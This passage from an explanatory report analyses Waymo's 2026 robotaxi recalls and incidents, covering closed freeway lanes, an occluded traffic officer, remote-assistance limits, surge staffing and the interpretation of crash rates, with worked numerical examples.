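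Waymo also suspended service in San Antonio. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). If any of those cars entered the water after 20 April, the first limits were too narrow. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) described the permanent remedy as still under development and asked Waymo for an amended report. In November, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) listed flooding among the conditions that self-driving vehicles had recently handled badly in California.

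### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks or by the police. The dates up to June come from Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong summarised the later filing from November in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
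| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | No incidents listed | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
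| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes | Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and California banned its driverless cars from freeways |

None of the closed-lane incidents in the November filing caused a collision or injury. The 13 incidents in April and May occurred on only three dates, so they provide much less variety than 13 separate closures would.

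Waymo's June filing says the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car with the second fault could recognise the cones and still drive between them to avoid a vehicle it rated as more dangerous. More recordings of cones could correct the first fault but might not help with the second. The filing does not establish how many cars had each fault. In Phoenix, at least, the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

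The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help cars that had entered roadworks. The incidents in October and November show that these measures were not enough, but they don't show which measures failed.

Road agencies announce many closures in advance, so a developer can test such a repair by sending cars to them with specialists behind the wheel. But even a fairly large test can miss the fault. If a car enters a closed lane at one in every 1,000 closures, a test of 300 closures has a 74% chance of finding no failure. A fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week will still enter about one closed lane a week. The June filing does not include the number of closures Waymo tested.

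The three incidents on 9 November also show how a limit can fail. A rule that keeps cars out of closed lanes, like one that excludes fog from an operational design domain, works only if something detects the condition, and the cars may have had trouble detecting the closures. A ban on all freeway driving is much broader, but the operator can enforce it with a map. Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) that Waymo eventually suspended freeway rides in every city where it had offered them, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. The company can therefore still record closures during the suspension.

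Before it reviews the ban, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing all the traffic on a San Francisco freeway. A dataset limited to cones and closure signs would not have included this kind of closure.

### An officer hidden from view

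Waymo filed a second recall in November over junctions where a person directs traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), one of its cars stopped on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

The car had interpreted the signal correctly, but its software did not reliably retain it once the officer was out of sight. Training on separate images could reinforce this mistake, because "go" is usually the right label for a clear junction with no visible officer. The developer needs continuous recordings in which the officer disappears for several seconds and the correct action remains "stop". Waymo finished installing its correction on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo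 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

### What remote assistance has to do

Koopman doubts that training will eliminate the heavy tail of rare events in the foreseeable future, because those events are so varied and the world keeps changing. He thinks that reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on people who can help remotely when a car meets something unfamiliar.

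The evidence is not strong enough to support his view that the industry's use of remote assistants is an admission that training alone has failed. A company might use assistants temporarily, and the number of requests per mile could fall as its software improves. Waymo's difficulties with school buses, floods and roadworks show how hard it can be to fix a known weakness. But they are little evidence of how many unknown weaknesses remain, because any careful list of hazards would include all three.

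Koopman sets four conditions for remote assistance to be safe:

1. The car must recognise when it needs help. Learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and detectors for unusual inputs miss many of them.
2. The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the request. For example, the car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier.
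3. The assistant must have enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
4. The operator must keep assistants' mistakes rare through training and monitoring, because the car often cannot detect a wrong answer.

On 12 January the car stopped and requested help, and it could have waited for a correct answer. The error was in the assistant's understanding or judgement. The cars that missed the closure signs in Phoenix probably detected nothing that would prompt a request, so even a perfect assistant would not have kept them out of the roadworks.

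Suppose a car requests help in 90% of the situations it cannot handle, and assistants resolve 99% of those correctly. Then 89.1% of these situations are resolved. Raising the assistants' success rate to 99.9% increases this only to 89.9%, because most failures occur in the 10% of situations where the car doesn't request help. Making the car request help more often would reduce failures more, but it would also produce more unnecessary requests.

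Delay is a particular problem on freeways. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. A car at 65 mph (29 m/s) travels 580 m in 20 seconds, far enough to pass a work crew. The car therefore has to slow down before the assistant answers, and stopping in a live lane creates a new danger.

Operators can also handle answers in a way that reduces the harm from mistakes. An assistant who wrongly confirms that a school bus has its signals on delays the car by a minute or so, while one who wrongly denies it may cause the car to endanger a child. An operator could therefore let one assistant tell the car to wait but require two to tell it to proceed. The second assistant would need to watch the video without seeing the first answer, and both could still make the same mistake if the picture were poor.

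### When many vehicles need help at once

A power cut can turn off hundreds of traffic lights within seconds. During widespread outages in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, as IBTimes UK reported in *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Koopman says operators need enough remote assistants to handle a surge during events such as power cuts, and he wants them to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before one happens.

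Staffing that is adequate in normal conditions can fail when conditions change. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes an assistant one minute. On average 17 assistants are busy, so a staff of 25 is comfortable. If the traffic lights go out, and each car reaches a junction after every two minutes of driving and asks for permission to cross, the 25 assistants can still answer only 25 cars a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving, one receiving help and 37 waiting at a junction, where it blocks other traffic.

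Avoiding the queue entirely would take about 333 assistants. The operator could instead let cars handle a dark signal without requesting help, by treating it as an all-way stop, as California requires drivers to do. That removes most requests, but a car that misclassifies a working light as dark could then cross on red. The operator can also stop sending cars into the affected area and park those already there before they reach a junction.

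California's new rules require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically request that cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car stuck in a queue may be unable to leave in that time, so the operator has to act before gridlock forms.

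Shared software can also make failures cluster. Five Waymo cars entered roadworks in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software and have much the same view of a closure, so after one misreads it, the next may be more likely to repeat the mistake than a second human driver would be. If ten cars an hour approach the closure and staff take half an hour to notice the first mistake, five more cars may repeat it. An operator can reduce these repeats by automatically closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car does something unexpected there, though this causes some needless detours.

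### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

Waymo answers criticism of these incidents by pointing to its overall record. In December 2025 it claimed that, in the cities where it operates, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR noted that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer. By November 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

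Raw crash counts are weak evidence against these figures because they depend heavily on how many cars Waymo operates and how far they drive. Land Line reported that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of self-driving vehicles in California by 19 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

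But a fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still do very badly in one rare condition, like the detector in an earlier example that missed every wheelchair user. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, including an average of 0.01 in closed freeway lanes. A robotaxi fleet has 18 injury crashes over the same distance, or 82% fewer. If the fleet crashes in closed lanes 100 times as often as human drivers do, those lanes account for one of its 18 crashes. Eliminating that crash would improve the overall reduction only from 82% to 83%.

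The school-bus violations and closed-lane incidents in Waymo's recall filings caused no collisions, so they do not count toward its crash rate, but as near misses they are still evidence of risk.

Judging how well a system handles a particular condition requires its failure rate in that condition. Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing stopped school buses, and 24 of them, or about 0.3%, went to Waymo. If Waymo cars made up 1% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they committed violations about a third as often as average, but if they made up 0.1%, the rate was more than three times the average. Without the number of encounters, the citations support neither Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers around school buses nor the opposite claim.

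A police official in Austin also compared Waymo with human drivers, noting that about 98% of people who received one citation did not receive a second. This comparison treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver, which is a reasonable way to judge whether the company corrected a fault after learning about it, because all the cars run similar software. But it exaggerates the risk from each car, since a fleet meets far more school buses than one person does.

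The overall crash rate is more useful for deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a city, and the rate in closed lanes for deciding whether to allow them on freeways. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on other streets.
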